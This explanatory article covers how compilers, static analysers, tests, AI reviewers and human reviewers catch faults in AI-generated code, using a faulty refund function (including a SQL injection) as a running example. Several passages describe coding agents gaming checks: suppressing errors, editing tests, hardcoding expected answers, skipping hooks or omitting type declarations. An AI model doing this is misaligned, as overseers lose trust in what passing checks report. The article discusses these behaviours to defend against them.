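# Rules, AI reviewers and human reviewers as ways to control errors in AI-generated code

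## What can be wrong with generated code, and what each kind of check looks at

AI-generated code is software that a language model writes from a description in ordinary language. The model may complete a single line in an editor, or it may work as an agent that reads a whole project, edits files and runs commands with little supervision. In some projects, models already write most of the code. For example, Anthropic's Claude models write roughly 90% of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

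Code from a model contains faults, as code from people does. A fault is any place where the code does something other than what people wanted, including security weaknesses. What people wanted may differ from what they typed, so code can follow the prompt exactly and still have a fault.

Three kinds of check can catch faults before users encounter them. A deterministic check is a program that applies fixed rules and always returns the same result for the same code. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads the code and judges it, and a human reviewer is a person who does the same.

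### A refund function with five faults

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent for a way to give refunds. The prompt says that a customer can return an order within 30 days and gets the price of the item back. The agent, here the generator, looks through the shop's code and writes this function in Python:

```python
from datetime import date

def refund_order(request, db, payments):
    order = db.query_one(
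        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '" + request.form["order_id"] + "'")
    if order is None or order.refunded:
        return "There is nothing to refund."
    if (date.today() - order.purchased_on).days > 30:
        return "The refund period is over."
    payments.issue_refund(order.payment_id, order.list_price)
    db.mark_refunded(order.id)
    return "Your refund is on its way."
```

It looks reasonable, and it has five faults:

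- (a) It calls `payments.issue_refund`, and the shop's payment library has no method of that name.
- (b) It builds the database query from raw user input. Someone who types a fragment of query language in place of an order number can change what the database does.
- (c) It allows a refund on day 31 of a 30-day window. The shop counts the day of purchase as day 1, so day 31 falls 30 days after the purchase, and 30 is not greater than 30.
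- (d) It never checks that the person asking for the refund owns the order.
- (e) It refunds the list price, where the business wanted to return the price paid. A customer who bought an 80-euro jacket for 60 euros in a sale gets 80 back.

### From prompt to production

Before the function can go into the running shop, the agent bundles its edits into a change, which most programmers call a pull request, and submits it for inclusion in the shared codebase. Merging the change means accepting it into that codebase.

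Generated code can be checked at several points. While the agent works, it can run the code and the tests and read the error messages. Once it submits the change, a server reruns the tests in a clean environment (continuous integration), and an AI reviewer can comment on particular lines. A person may then read the change and approve it. After the merge, the shop deploys the new version to production, the system that customers use. An escaped fault, one that has passed every check, then shows up as a crash, a complaint or lost money.

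Some checks are gates, meaning that a failure blocks the merge, while others only produce comments. The Claude Code team uses both, in an order described in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by the blogger paddo. Claude first runs the tests and the build, and a second instance of Claude reads the edits without seeing the conversation that produced them. After submission, several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and only the findings that pass the vote appear on the change. A separate security review follows. Open security findings and failing tests block the merge. A classifier then sorts the change by risk, and human approval depends on that risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) gives the team's stated aim, which is to spend as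 little human review time as possible without increasing the number of incidents or reverts (changes that a team has to undo).

In Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a guide for teams that use Claude, the AI reviewer's findings do not approve or block a change on their own, though a team can choose to let them block it. A code owner, the person responsible for that part of the codebase, must still approve the change.

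### Where each check gets its idea of "right"

Every check compares the code with an oracle, which is software testers' term for whatever specifies the right behaviour. The three kinds of check differ most in their oracles.

A deterministic check relies on a rule or an expected result that someone wrote down beforehand. A type checker applies rules about which kinds of value may go where. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, looks for suspicious patterns from a list. A test compares the code's output for a given input with the expected output. Some teams also write a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and test the code against it or prove that the code satisfies it. None of these checks covers behaviour that nobody wrote down. A test is also wrong if its expected output is wrong, which is a concern when the code generator writes the tests too.

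An AI reviewer relies on a model's judgement, so nobody has to write a rule first. The model judges a change using what it learned about code in training and whatever else it receives, such as the prompt, the description of the change or the surrounding files. Because the standard is not written down, the verdict can differ from one run to the next, and a team cannot look up the reason for it.

A human reviewer may know what people wanted, including things that no file records, such as a promise the shop made to its customers or the reason for last year's policy change. But a colleague from another team may know no more about refunds than what is in the prompt. Reviewers are also short of time, now that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

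Knowledge can move between these oracles. Once a person writes an expectation as a test, a machine can check it on every later change.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a check does. Suppose a batch of changes contains 20 faults. A check produces 16 reports, of which 12 point to real faults and 4 to code that is fine. Those 4 are false alarms. Recall is the share of the faults present that the check finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real:

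recall = 12 / 20 = 60%

precision = 12 / 16 = 75%

The check missed 8 faults, and they escape unless another check finds them.

Precision and recall have to be read together, because a check can score well on one and badly on the other. A check that flags every line of code has a recall of 100% and a precision close to zero, while a check that correctly reports just one of the 20 faults has a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%. Recall is harder to measure. Measuring precision only requires somebody to decide which of the 16 reports are real, but measuring recall requires knowing that there were 20 faults, and nobody knows the total in real code. Researchers get around this by planting faults or by using old code whose bugs have since been found, but neither method gives quite the mix of faults that a team will meet in future code.

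That mix matters because an average doesn't show it. A recall of 60% could mean that the check finds 60% of each kind of fault, or that it finds every misspelt name and no other faults.

### Five kinds of fault

The most basic fault is code that does not compile or run. A compiler translates source code into something the machine can execute, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Code that compiles can still crash when it runs. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) studied 86,726 samples of faulty generated code, of which 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 hit an error while running. The samples are answers to programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust, written by GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-oss 120b, DeepSeek-Coder-v2 and three Qwen2.5 models. GPT-4.1-mini also sorted the failures by cause. On 600 samples that people had labelled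 by hand, its labels exactly matched theirs in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the type of failure.

Many of the mistakes are ordinary. In C++, 57% of the compile errors were missing imports, where the code uses part of a library without the line that loads it. In Java and Rust, the most common error was a value of the wrong type, at 43% in each. Models also used undefined variables and functions, the same kind of error as fault (a).

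The study doesn't show how often current agents make such mistakes, because it leaves out the strongest recent models and its models wrote without the help of a code editor or a person. Even among the seven models tested, error counts varied widely. In C++, GPT-oss 120b produced 102 compile errors, one of them a missing import, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5 14b produced 2,486, including 1,331 missing imports. A more durable result is that fixing a crude error often leaves a subtler one behind. When models received the error message for a missing import and tried again, the error disappeared in about 80% of cases, but only 12% of the programs then passed all their tests, while the other 68% compiled and still failed.

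Known insecure patterns are ways of writing code that work in ordinary use but that an attacker can exploit. Fault (b), known as SQL injection, is a standard example. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took functions that people had written for open-source projects, had models write their own versions from the functions' descriptions, and ran static analysers over both. In Python and Java, the models' code had more security findings than the human code, and more severe ones. In C, the human code had more of the severe memory-safety findings. Better models clearly still produce insecure patterns. When the researchers later gave 600 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than those in the main comparison, the analysers reported security findings on roughly a third of them, mostly injection and faults in code that does several things at once.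 That rate shouldn't be expected in everyday work, because the tasks came from a set picked for being prone to such problems, and some of the findings may be false alarms.

Wrong logic at boundaries means code that is right for typical inputs but wrong at the edge, like the refund on day 31. The closest match in Nogueira and colleagues' data is the out-of-bounds error, where a program reads past the end of a list. It was the most common runtime error in C, C++ and Java, and its share across those languages and Rust grew from 36% on the easiest problems to 48% on the hardest. In Rust, 44% of runtime errors were numeric overflows, in which a result is too large for the space reserved for it, compared with under 6% in each of the other languages. This is probably because Rust, in the mode that programmers use for testing, stops the program when a number overflows, while C, C++ and Java continue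 with a wrong number.

That study leaves out wrong answers that raise no error, because classifying them requires knowing what the program was for. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap. Its current version covers 126 peer-reviewed studies, the latest from June 2026. Of these, 83% report functional bugs, meaning wrong output or the wrong feature, and the most common type of functional bug is an error of meaning or logic. Stability bugs, a broad class that runs from poor error handling to code that is hard to maintain, appear in 59% of the studies, and syntax errors in 48%. These percentages count studies rather than bugs, so a paper that mentions one logic error counts as much as a paper that found a thousand.

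The review also covers languages and models unevenly. Python appears in nearly half of the studies, Java in 27%, and JavaScript and C++ in 8% each. OpenAI's GPT models appear in 85%, Claude and Gemini in fewer than 10% each, and Claude Code in one study. Gao and colleagues excluded studies that deal mainly with security.

A missing requirement is something the code should do but does not, such as the ownership check in fault (d). Nogueira and colleagues note that generated programs often lack basic input checks. Improta and colleagues found that the models' functions had roughly half the lines and half the branching of the human ones. A branch is a point where code tests a condition, so fewer branches could well mean fewer safeguards. It could also mean that the human function handles special cases that were added over years and never mentioned in its description. In that case, the request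 omitted the requirement, so the generator had little chance of meeting it.

The last kind of fault is code that runs correctly but serves the wrong purpose. In fault (e), the prompt asked for the price of the item, and the function returns a price for that item, but not the one intended. Gao and colleagues cite a similar case in which a lease to be handled on a blockchain stated its amounts in US dollars, but the generated code treated them as amounts of the cryptocurrency Ether. They also cite a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who named misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and overlooked edge cases as the bugs that were hard to diagnose. Misunderstandings were also harder to fix, because they required a new prompt or a lot of manual work.

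There is little research on how common such misunderstandings are. Half of the studies in the review rely on public datasets such as HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, each with a description and tests. These exercises have no customer whose needs could differ from the description. Yet such misunderstandings may account for a growing share of faults. Gao and colleagues compared studies of successive GPT models up to GPT-4o and saw low-level bugs recede while errors of logic and meaning became more prominent. They warn that researchers find more kinds of bug in the models they test most, so the trend is only suggestive.

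## Setting up fixed rules: compilers, type checkers and static analysis

Low-level mistakes may be getting rarer in generated code, and they are the easiest to catch because a tool can find many of them without running the code. Of the five faults in the refund function, a type checker can catch the missing method (a) and a static analyser can catch the injection (b), though both tools need some setup first.

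### How a type checker rejects a program

A type checker works out the type of each expression in a program, such as number or text, and compares it with what the surrounding code allows. Python doesn't do this by itself. It looks up `payments.issue_refund` only when it reaches that line, so the refund function would load normally and then crash on the first valid refund. Separate type checkers, such as mypy, do the lookup before the program runs.

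On the function as the agent wrote it, mypy would report nothing, because by default it skips functions that don't declare any types. The team first has to state what `payments` is and which methods it has:

```python
class PaymentClient:
    def refund(self, payment_id: str, amount: Decimal) -> None: ...

def refund_order(request: Request, db: Database,
                 payments: PaymentClient) -> str:
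    ...
```

The checker parses the function into a tree of expressions. When it reaches the call, it looks up the type of `payments`, searches the methods of `PaymentClient` and finds no `issue_refund`. It reports the line and exits with an error code, which a server can use to block the merge. If the agent had written `payments.refund`, the checker would then have checked the number and types of the arguments. A team should also make missing type declarations an error, or an agent can avoid the check by leaving them out.

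Fault (e) passes the type checker because the list price and the price paid are both decimal numbers. The team could turn (e) into a type error by declaring the two prices as separate types and letting `refund` accept only the price paid, but somebody would have to foresee that the prices could be confused.

### How an analyser traces untrusted input

Fault (b) also passes the type checker, because a harmless order number and an attack are both text. To find injections, many static analysers use taint analysis, which marks data from outside as tainted and follows it through the program. The analyser needs a list of sources, where untrusted data enters, a list of sinks, where such data is dangerous, and a list of steps that make the data safe. In the refund function it goes like this:

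1. `request.form["order_id"]` is a source, so its value is tainted.
2. Joining pieces of text with `+` passes the taint on, so the whole query is tainted.
3. The query goes into `db.query_one`, which is a sink.
4. Nothing on the way makes the value safe, so the analyser reports the line.

The usual fix is to send the query and the order number to the database separately, so that the database never treats the number as part of the query. Because `query_one` is the shop's own method, somebody has to add it to the list of sinks unless the analyser can follow the call into the shop's database code.

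Static analysis tools differ in how much of a program they analyze together. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ones. Bandit builds a syntax tree of a Python program and runs security checks on it. Semgrep matches the code against patterns that look much like code. CodeQL stores the code in a database and can trace data across functions, but this analysis takes too long to repeat after every line a model writes.

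### Where a rule can act

Fixed rules can be applied earliest while the model is writing. A model writes in tokens, fragments of a few characters, by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one. In type-constrained decoding, a checker rejects any token after which the program could no longer become well-typed, and the model picks again. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes such a checker for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` takes text. The checker rejects the model's own continuation, which would have caused a type error, then searches for ways to convert a number to text and allows `.toString()`, which the model writes.

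The experiments covered six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. Type errors made up 94% of compile errors on average, and the method removed more than half of all compile errors. The share of new programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms. Generation took 39% longer on one set of exercises and 52% longer on another.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) ran the same six models in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* and got the opposite result, with constrained models mostly solving fewer problems. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, solved 72% of one set with the constraint and 82% without it. Constrained models did worse because the checker supports only part of TypeScript. It rejects legal calls to functions that are defined later in the file. In one case, a model without constraints called a helper named `isPalindrome` and defined it afterwards.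 With the constraint on, the checker blocked that name, so the model completed the letters `is` as the existing function `isNaN`, and the program compiled but was wrong.

The two results are compatible. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint and used the constraint only to retry the failures, so the checker's lack of support for some legal code did no harm. That seems the right way to use the constraint, but the method requires the model's full token probabilities, which commercial services did not offer in 2025.

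Most teams can instead run ordinary checks after each edit and return the errors to the agent. *AgenticTyper* (2026), a system that adds types to old JavaScript projects, does this with a hook, which is a script that runs automatically after every edit. The hook translates the edited code into plain JavaScript and compares it with the original to check whether the agent has changed what the program does.

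Feedback from a static analyzer can also break generated code. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after every line a model wrote and, when it raised an alert, deleted the flagged code and added the warning to the prompt. In one set of web applications, Semgrep flagged the setting that lets a server accept connections from outside its container, which the task required. The prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. The models still removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the servers unreachable.

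On tasks chosen to trigger analyser warnings, the same method did help the strongest of the three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The share of its programs that both worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%, using 1.7 times as many output tokens. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own code raised the share to 63.5% but used 18 times as many. The two older Qwen2.5 models did not improve, mainly because they often broke the program when a fix required restructuring it.

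A check on the server before the merge comes late, but it covers every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it. An agent may be able to skip or edit a hook in its own workspace, but it should not be able to skip or edit the server check, so changes to the rules need separate approval.

### Turning a repeated mistake into a rule

General rule sets don't include rules specific to one company's code, so teams write their own. A team at OpenAI used the company's coding agent, Codex, to write all the code for a product of about a million lines. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team records review comments and bugs as documentation, and turns them into linters (static analysers for style and simple mistakes) when documentation isn't enough. Codex writes the linters too, and their error messages include repair instructions because an agent will read them. Some rules restrict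 which layers of the program may depend on which others, and some limit file size.

Suppose that agents at the shop keep forgetting to check who owns an order, as in fault (d). A missing check is hard for a rule to find, because there is no line to match. The team can often get around this by reorganising the code so that the mistake requires a line that a rule can forbid. Here it could write one function that returns an order only to its owner, and then ban direct database queries from the code that handles customers' requests. As a Semgrep rule:

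```yaml
rules:
  - id: no-direct-queries-in-handlers
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: >-
      Do not query the database here. Call
      orders.find_for_customer(order_id, customer),
      which checks that the customer owns the order.
    pattern: $DB.query_one(...)
    paths:
      include:
        - "shop/handlers/**"
```

`$DB` stands for any expression and the three dots for any arguments, so the rule matches every call to a method named `query_one` in that folder. It also helps with fault (b) if the new function passes the order number to the database safely. Before switching the rule on, the team should try it on the faulty refund function and on a corrected one, then run it on the whole codebase to see how many legitimate lines it reports. An agent could still call another query method, so the list of banned calls will probably grow.

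No rule of this kind will catch fault (c), because both `> 30` and `>= 30` are ordinary code and the choice between them depends on the shop's refund policy.

Some teams give coding agents written rules that a linter could enforce instead. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) examined the files where projects keep standing instructions for agents and confirmed 58 cases of this problem, which it calls lint leakage. Examples include instructions about indentation and line length. A model may overlook a sentence in a long file, but a linter applies its rules every time and takes up no room in the prompt.

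### How much security analysers find

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human judgement on 1,080 Python samples written by GPT-4o, now an old model. The samples cover 108 tasks, with ten samples per task, and each task targets one weakness. One reviewer labelled all the samples and a second labelled a tenth of them, with very high agreement. The reviewers found the target weakness in 39% of the samples (about 421).

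CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67, and Semgrep had 0.54 and 0.52. The paper also has a row for both tools, with 0.30 and 0.76. If that row covers the samples that both tools flagged, as the caption of a related chart suggests, these are the approximate counts:

| Flagged by | Samples flagged | Vulnerable | False alarms | Vulnerable but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 214 | 143 | 71 | 278 |
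| Semgrep | 437 | 227 | 210 | 194 |
| Both | 166 | 126 | 40 | 295 |
| At least one | 485 | 244 | 241 | 177 |

Together, the tools find about 58% of the vulnerable samples. They would find about 70% if their misses were independent. Semgrep finds 227 vulnerable samples, and CodeQL adds only about 17 more. Acting only on reports that the tools share removes most of the false alarms but misses 70% of the vulnerable samples.

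Firouzi and Ghafari also state that 61% of CodeQL's verdicts and 65% of Semgrep's match the human labels. Those figures don't follow from the tools' recall and precision. CodeQL correctly flags 143 samples and correctly passes about 588 of the 659 secure ones, so it matches the labels on about 731 of the 1,080 samples, or 68%. The same calculation for Semgrep gives 63%. Agreement is also a weak measure here, because a tool that passed every sample would match the labels 61% of the time.

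The reviewers judged only the target weakness, so a "secure" sample may have other problems. The results would also look different with another mix of weaknesses. Lunghi and colleagues found a large difference between sets of tasks when they ran Semgrep and Bandit on programs that worked but were insecure. On one benchmark, the tools flagged 4% to 6% of these programs. On the tasks chosen to trigger warnings, they flagged 80% to 94%, but they flagged secure programs nearly as often.

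### Why tools disagree

The choice of tool can even reverse a comparison. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) applied several tools to 8,918 C++ programs. Three open models wrote 7,223 of the programs and people wrote the other 1,695, all for the same 851 programming-contest problems. Two of the tools, cppcheck and clang-tidy, are static analysers. The study also used sanitizers, which add checks to a program to report memory errors and numeric overflows while it runs on test inputs. The last tool, ESBMC, is a bounded model checker. It translates a program into logical formulas and searches for any input that causes an error, up to a fixed number of rounds through each loop.

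| Tool | Share of generated programs flagged | Share of human programs flagged | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% | programs that compiled |
| cppcheck | 38% | 45% | all programs |
| clang-tidy | 30% | 59% | all programs |
| ESBMC | 57% | 60% | programs with a verdict |

The sanitizers flag generated code 3.6 times as often as human code, while the other tools flag human code more often. The sanitizer reports are the most trustworthy, because each one records an error that actually happened. But the comparison somewhat favors the human programs, which the contests had accepted, while the models' programs were unfiltered attempts. Among programs with tests to run, 75% of the human ones passed them all, against 19% of the generated ones. When Mahmud and colleagues adjusted for test results, the odds of a sanitizer error were still about twice as high for generated code.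 Among programs that passed every test, the sanitizers found errors in 1.8% of generated programs and 3.6% of human ones, but only 41 programs were flagged. The models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) are much less capable than today's best.

The tools disagree partly because they examine different runs of a program. One generated program subtracts 1 from an input number `n`. ESBMC flags the subtraction because it overflows when `n` is the smallest value its type can hold. None of the tests uses that value, so the sanitizers find nothing. Another program counts the iterations of a loop that can run more than two billion times, enough to overflow the counter. The sanitizers catch this on three of the eight tests, but ESBMC passes the program because it follows each loop for only ten iterations.

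The tools also check for different things. Most cppcheck findings concern code quality, and longer programs have more of them. *LLM-CSEC* (2025), a study of generated C and C++ code, attributes the differences between CodeQL and another security analyser, Snyk Code, partly to their separate sets of queries. A tool may also fail to analyse a program. ESBMC reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs, even after the researchers removed the constructs it most often failed to read.

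A team that combines tools is likely to gain more from a second tool that works differently from the first. CodeQL and Semgrep both search source code for known weaknesses, and Semgrep finds most of what CodeQL finds. The sanitizers and ESBMC, by contrast, overlap no more than chance would predict. Among programs that ran on tests and got an ESBMC verdict, ESBMC flagged 59% overall and 55% of those that the sanitizers had flagged. However, a tool that flags 59% of programs will produce a lot to sort through.

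### Repeatable verdicts and correct ones

A fixed rule gives the same result each time it checks the same code, so a developer can reproduce a failure, look up the rule and see when the problem is gone. Rerunning the check doesn't correct its errors, however. A second CodeQL run would miss the same 278 vulnerable samples as the first.

A clean report is weak evidence of security for the same reason, especially if the code was generated to pass the analyser. Lunghi and colleagues tried four ways of feeding analyser warnings to three models. In all 12 combinations, the share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose significantly, but a separate security judge confirmed a significant gain in only 2. The judge was a language model, and the two experts who checked its labels agreed with each other on only 66% of a sample, so the exact number is uncertain, although the gap is still large.

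The same tool can give different results on the same code. Two runs of ESBMC with the same settings gave different results for 537 programs, because checks are more likely to reach the time limit on a busy machine. Updating a tool or its rules can also change the result for unchanged code, so teams usually fix the version and choose when to update it.

### False alarms, suppressed warnings and cost

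Nearly half of Semgrep's 437 reports in Firouzi and Ghafari's study were false alarms. Developers who see many false alarms tend to ignore warnings, which at least leaves working code unchanged. A model may act on a false alarm and break the code, as the removed server setting shows. Lunghi and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out warnings that conflict with the task before the model receives them.

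Most analysers let programmers suppress a warning, often with a comment in the code. A narrow suppression covers one line, while a broad one may cover a whole class and hide warnings about code added later. For that reason, *CodeCureAgent* (2025), an agent that repairs or suppresses warnings, is instructed to prefer narrow suppressions. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also aims to make developers aware of useless suppressions and the risk of hiding a warning by accident.

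An agent can also easily make a check pass by suppressing the error. The agents in AgenticTyper are allowed to suppress a type error if they can't fix it without changing the program's behaviour, and they mark actual bugs for a person to look at. An agent without such instructions could suppress any error. One remedy is another fixed rule that sends any change that adds suppressions to a person.

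Type checkers and pattern-based analysers typically take seconds or minutes on a server and use no model tokens. Deeper analysis takes more computation, and Mahmud and colleagues allowed ESBMC up to a minute per program. Declaring types, listing sinks and sorting out false alarms takes more effort than running the rules, and a big rule set may not be worth that work. Of the 225 Semgrep rules that Lunghi and colleagues used, only 11 ever interrupted a model. Only one did more good than harm for more than one model, and it had a mechanical repair, replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one. It makes sense to start with a few rules that have similarly mechanical repairs.

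Agents can reduce the effort of writing rules. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor generated code. It then wrote its principles as mechanical rules, and agents now scan the code for violations on a schedule and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. People still supply the judgement behind the rules, by commenting in reviews and reading user reports.

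## Writing tests and proofs that the generator cannot satisfy by accident

Fixed rules miss fault (c), the refund on day 31. A test can catch it, but only if whoever writes the test knows the shop's refund policy. Somebody has to decide which result is right, and software testers call this the oracle problem.

The agent that wrote the refund function could also write its tests. Here is the window check on its own, with two tests of the kind an agent might add:

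```python
def refund_allowed(purchased_on, today):
    return (today - purchased_on).days <= 30

def test_last_day_of_window():
    assert refund_allowed(date(2026, 3, 1), date(2026, 3, 31))

def test_first_day_after_window():
    assert not refund_allowed(date(2026, 3, 1), date(2026, 4, 1))
```

Both tests pass. The agent took "within 30 days" to mean up to 30 days after the purchase, and wrote that reading into the code and then the tests. The shop counts 1 March as day 1, so 31 March is day 31 and the first test expects the wrong result. These tests also make the fault harder to remove. If a colleague corrects the comparison to `< 30`, the first test fails, and an agent told to make the tests pass may well put the fault back.

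*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well three open models from the DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 families test code. Each model wrote 50 tests per programming-contest problem, and few of the tests had the right expected output. The valid tests often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong solutions that people had submitted, and they caught every known wrong solution for fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' solutions passed the models' own tests much more easily than the contests' official tests. These models are old by now, but a newer model that misreads a policy can just as easily repeat the misreading in its tests.

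### Expected results from another party

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the generator write the expected results, preferably before the code exists, so that nobody can copy them from the code's output. At the shop, the person who handles refunds could supply two cases for a purchase made on 1 March: accept a refund on 30 March and refuse one on 31 March. The agent's code would fail the second case the first time it ran. Having a second agent write the expected results from the prompt alone is weaker, because it may misread the prompt in the same way.

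For some software, the expected test outputs can come from a published standard instead of the generator, but no such standard exists for a shop's refunds. Vaughan (2026) describes a project in which security software written by an agent had to pass known-answer tests, which pair inputs with official outputs from the US standards institute NIST.

Human knowledge can also improve tests that a model writes. When Ma and colleagues gave models simple hints from human solutions, such as boundary values, the share of problems on which the tests caught every known wrong solution rose from 11% to 15%. Their own system, SAGA, has a model analyze both correct and failed human solutions before it writes tests. Its tests caught 91% of the wrong solutions overall, but all of them on only 33% of the problems.

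Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. A test that expects the exact words "The refund period is over." would fail a correct function that returns a politer message.

### Testing with inputs that nobody chose

In property-based testing, the author states a rule that must hold for all inputs, and a tool generates the inputs. For the refund window, one such rule is that every purchase has exactly 30 days on which the customer can return it:

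```python
def test_window_length(purchased_on):
    days = [purchased_on + timedelta(days=n) for n in range(365)]
    assert sum(refund_allowed(purchased_on, day) for day in days) == 30
```

The tool calls this test with many purchase dates, and the faulty function fails on all of them because it allows 31 days. An author who has misread the policy could still write this test correctly, since the number 30 comes from the prompt. The choice of rule matters a lot, though, because the faulty function obeys the equally sensible rule that a customer who is too late today is also too late tomorrow. A test that a refund never exceeds the price paid would catch fault (e), if somebody thought to write it.

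A fuzzer feeds the program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and looks only for failures that would be wrong in almost any program, such as crashes, so it needs no rule about refunds. It could well find fault (b), since a stray quotation mark in an order number breaks the database query and causes an error. It would miss fault (c), because a refund on day 31 goes through without an error. Logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). The company tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

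A fuzzer also needs a harness, a small program that passes its inputs to the code being tested, and harnesses have faults too. FuzzingBrain (2026) checked 586 harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, and filed 53 fixes. Repairing broken harnesses exposed two bugs in the software being tested.

More random inputs help less and less. Ma and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula. Suppose that each test has a probability p of catching a certain fault, and that the tests tend to succeed or fail together, with an average correlation of ρ. Then n tests are worth about as much as this number of independent tests:

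n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If each test has a probability p = 0.1 of catching the fault and the correlation between tests is ρ = 0.1, 50 tests are equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones. They catch the fault 59% of the time, compared with 99.5% for 50 independent tests. Even an unlimited number would catch it only 65% of the time. The detection rates measured on contest problems levelled off in the same way. Adding a different kind of test, such as one aimed at the boundary, is therefore usually better than adding another thousand random ones.

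In differential testing, a tool runs the program under test and a second program, the oracle, on the same inputs and reports where they differ. In the project that Vaughan describes, the agent's code had to work with established programs such as OpenSSL and OpenSSH. The method is especially suited to rewrites, because the old code can serve as the oracle. Theorem's *lf-lean* applies the same idea to proofs. When a model translates code into another language, a tool derives the specification from the original code. Any fault in the old code then becomes part of the standard. Two versions by the same model may also agree because the model misread the task the same way both times.

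### Mutation testing and the mutation score

Mutation testing checks whether tests detect changes to the code. A tool makes small edits to the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each edited version, called a mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants killed.

The correct return window check is `(today - purchased_on).days < 30`. Two reasonable tests are that the shop accepts a return on day 5 and refuses one on day 60.

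| Mutant | Tests on days 5 and 60 | Tests on days 30 and 31 added |
|---|---|---|
| `<= 30` in place of `< 30` | survives | killed |
| `< 29` in place of `< 30` | survives | killed |
| `>= 30` in place of `< 30` | killed | killed |
| the two dates swapped | killed | killed |
| always allow the refund | killed | killed |
| **Mutation score** | **3 / 5 = 60%** | **5 / 5 = 100%** |

The first mutant is fault (c), so the two original tests would still have passed. The team can see from its survival where a test is missing.

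A high mutation score doesn't show that the expected results are right. The agent's own tests, run on its faulty function, would also kill every mutant of this kind, including the one that happens to be the correct version. Mutation testing is also slow, because the tool reruns the tests for each mutant. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them and somebody has to exclude them from the count.

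### What a passing result is worth

Code can pass all of a benchmark's tests and still be wrong. Ma and colleagues took language models' solutions that had passed all the tests in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, which has its own tests. Those tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones.

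Changes to real projects don't always have a clear right answer, as contest problems do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared automated tests with the judgement of four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

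Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with 34% acceptance, for example, scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the automated tests.

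Maintainers rejected some changes because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but rejected others only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The models also had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now several generations behind. A more recent benchmark, Cognition's FrontierCode, also measures whether maintainers would merge a change. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. That score is weak evidence about everyday changes, but it suggests that the gap had not closed by then.

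In METR's study, a test failure was much more informative than a pass. The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one issue.

Models sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by returning the expected answer for the test's exact input or by editing the test. A team can make this harder by keeping some tests where the agent cannot read them and by requiring separate approval for edits to existing tests.

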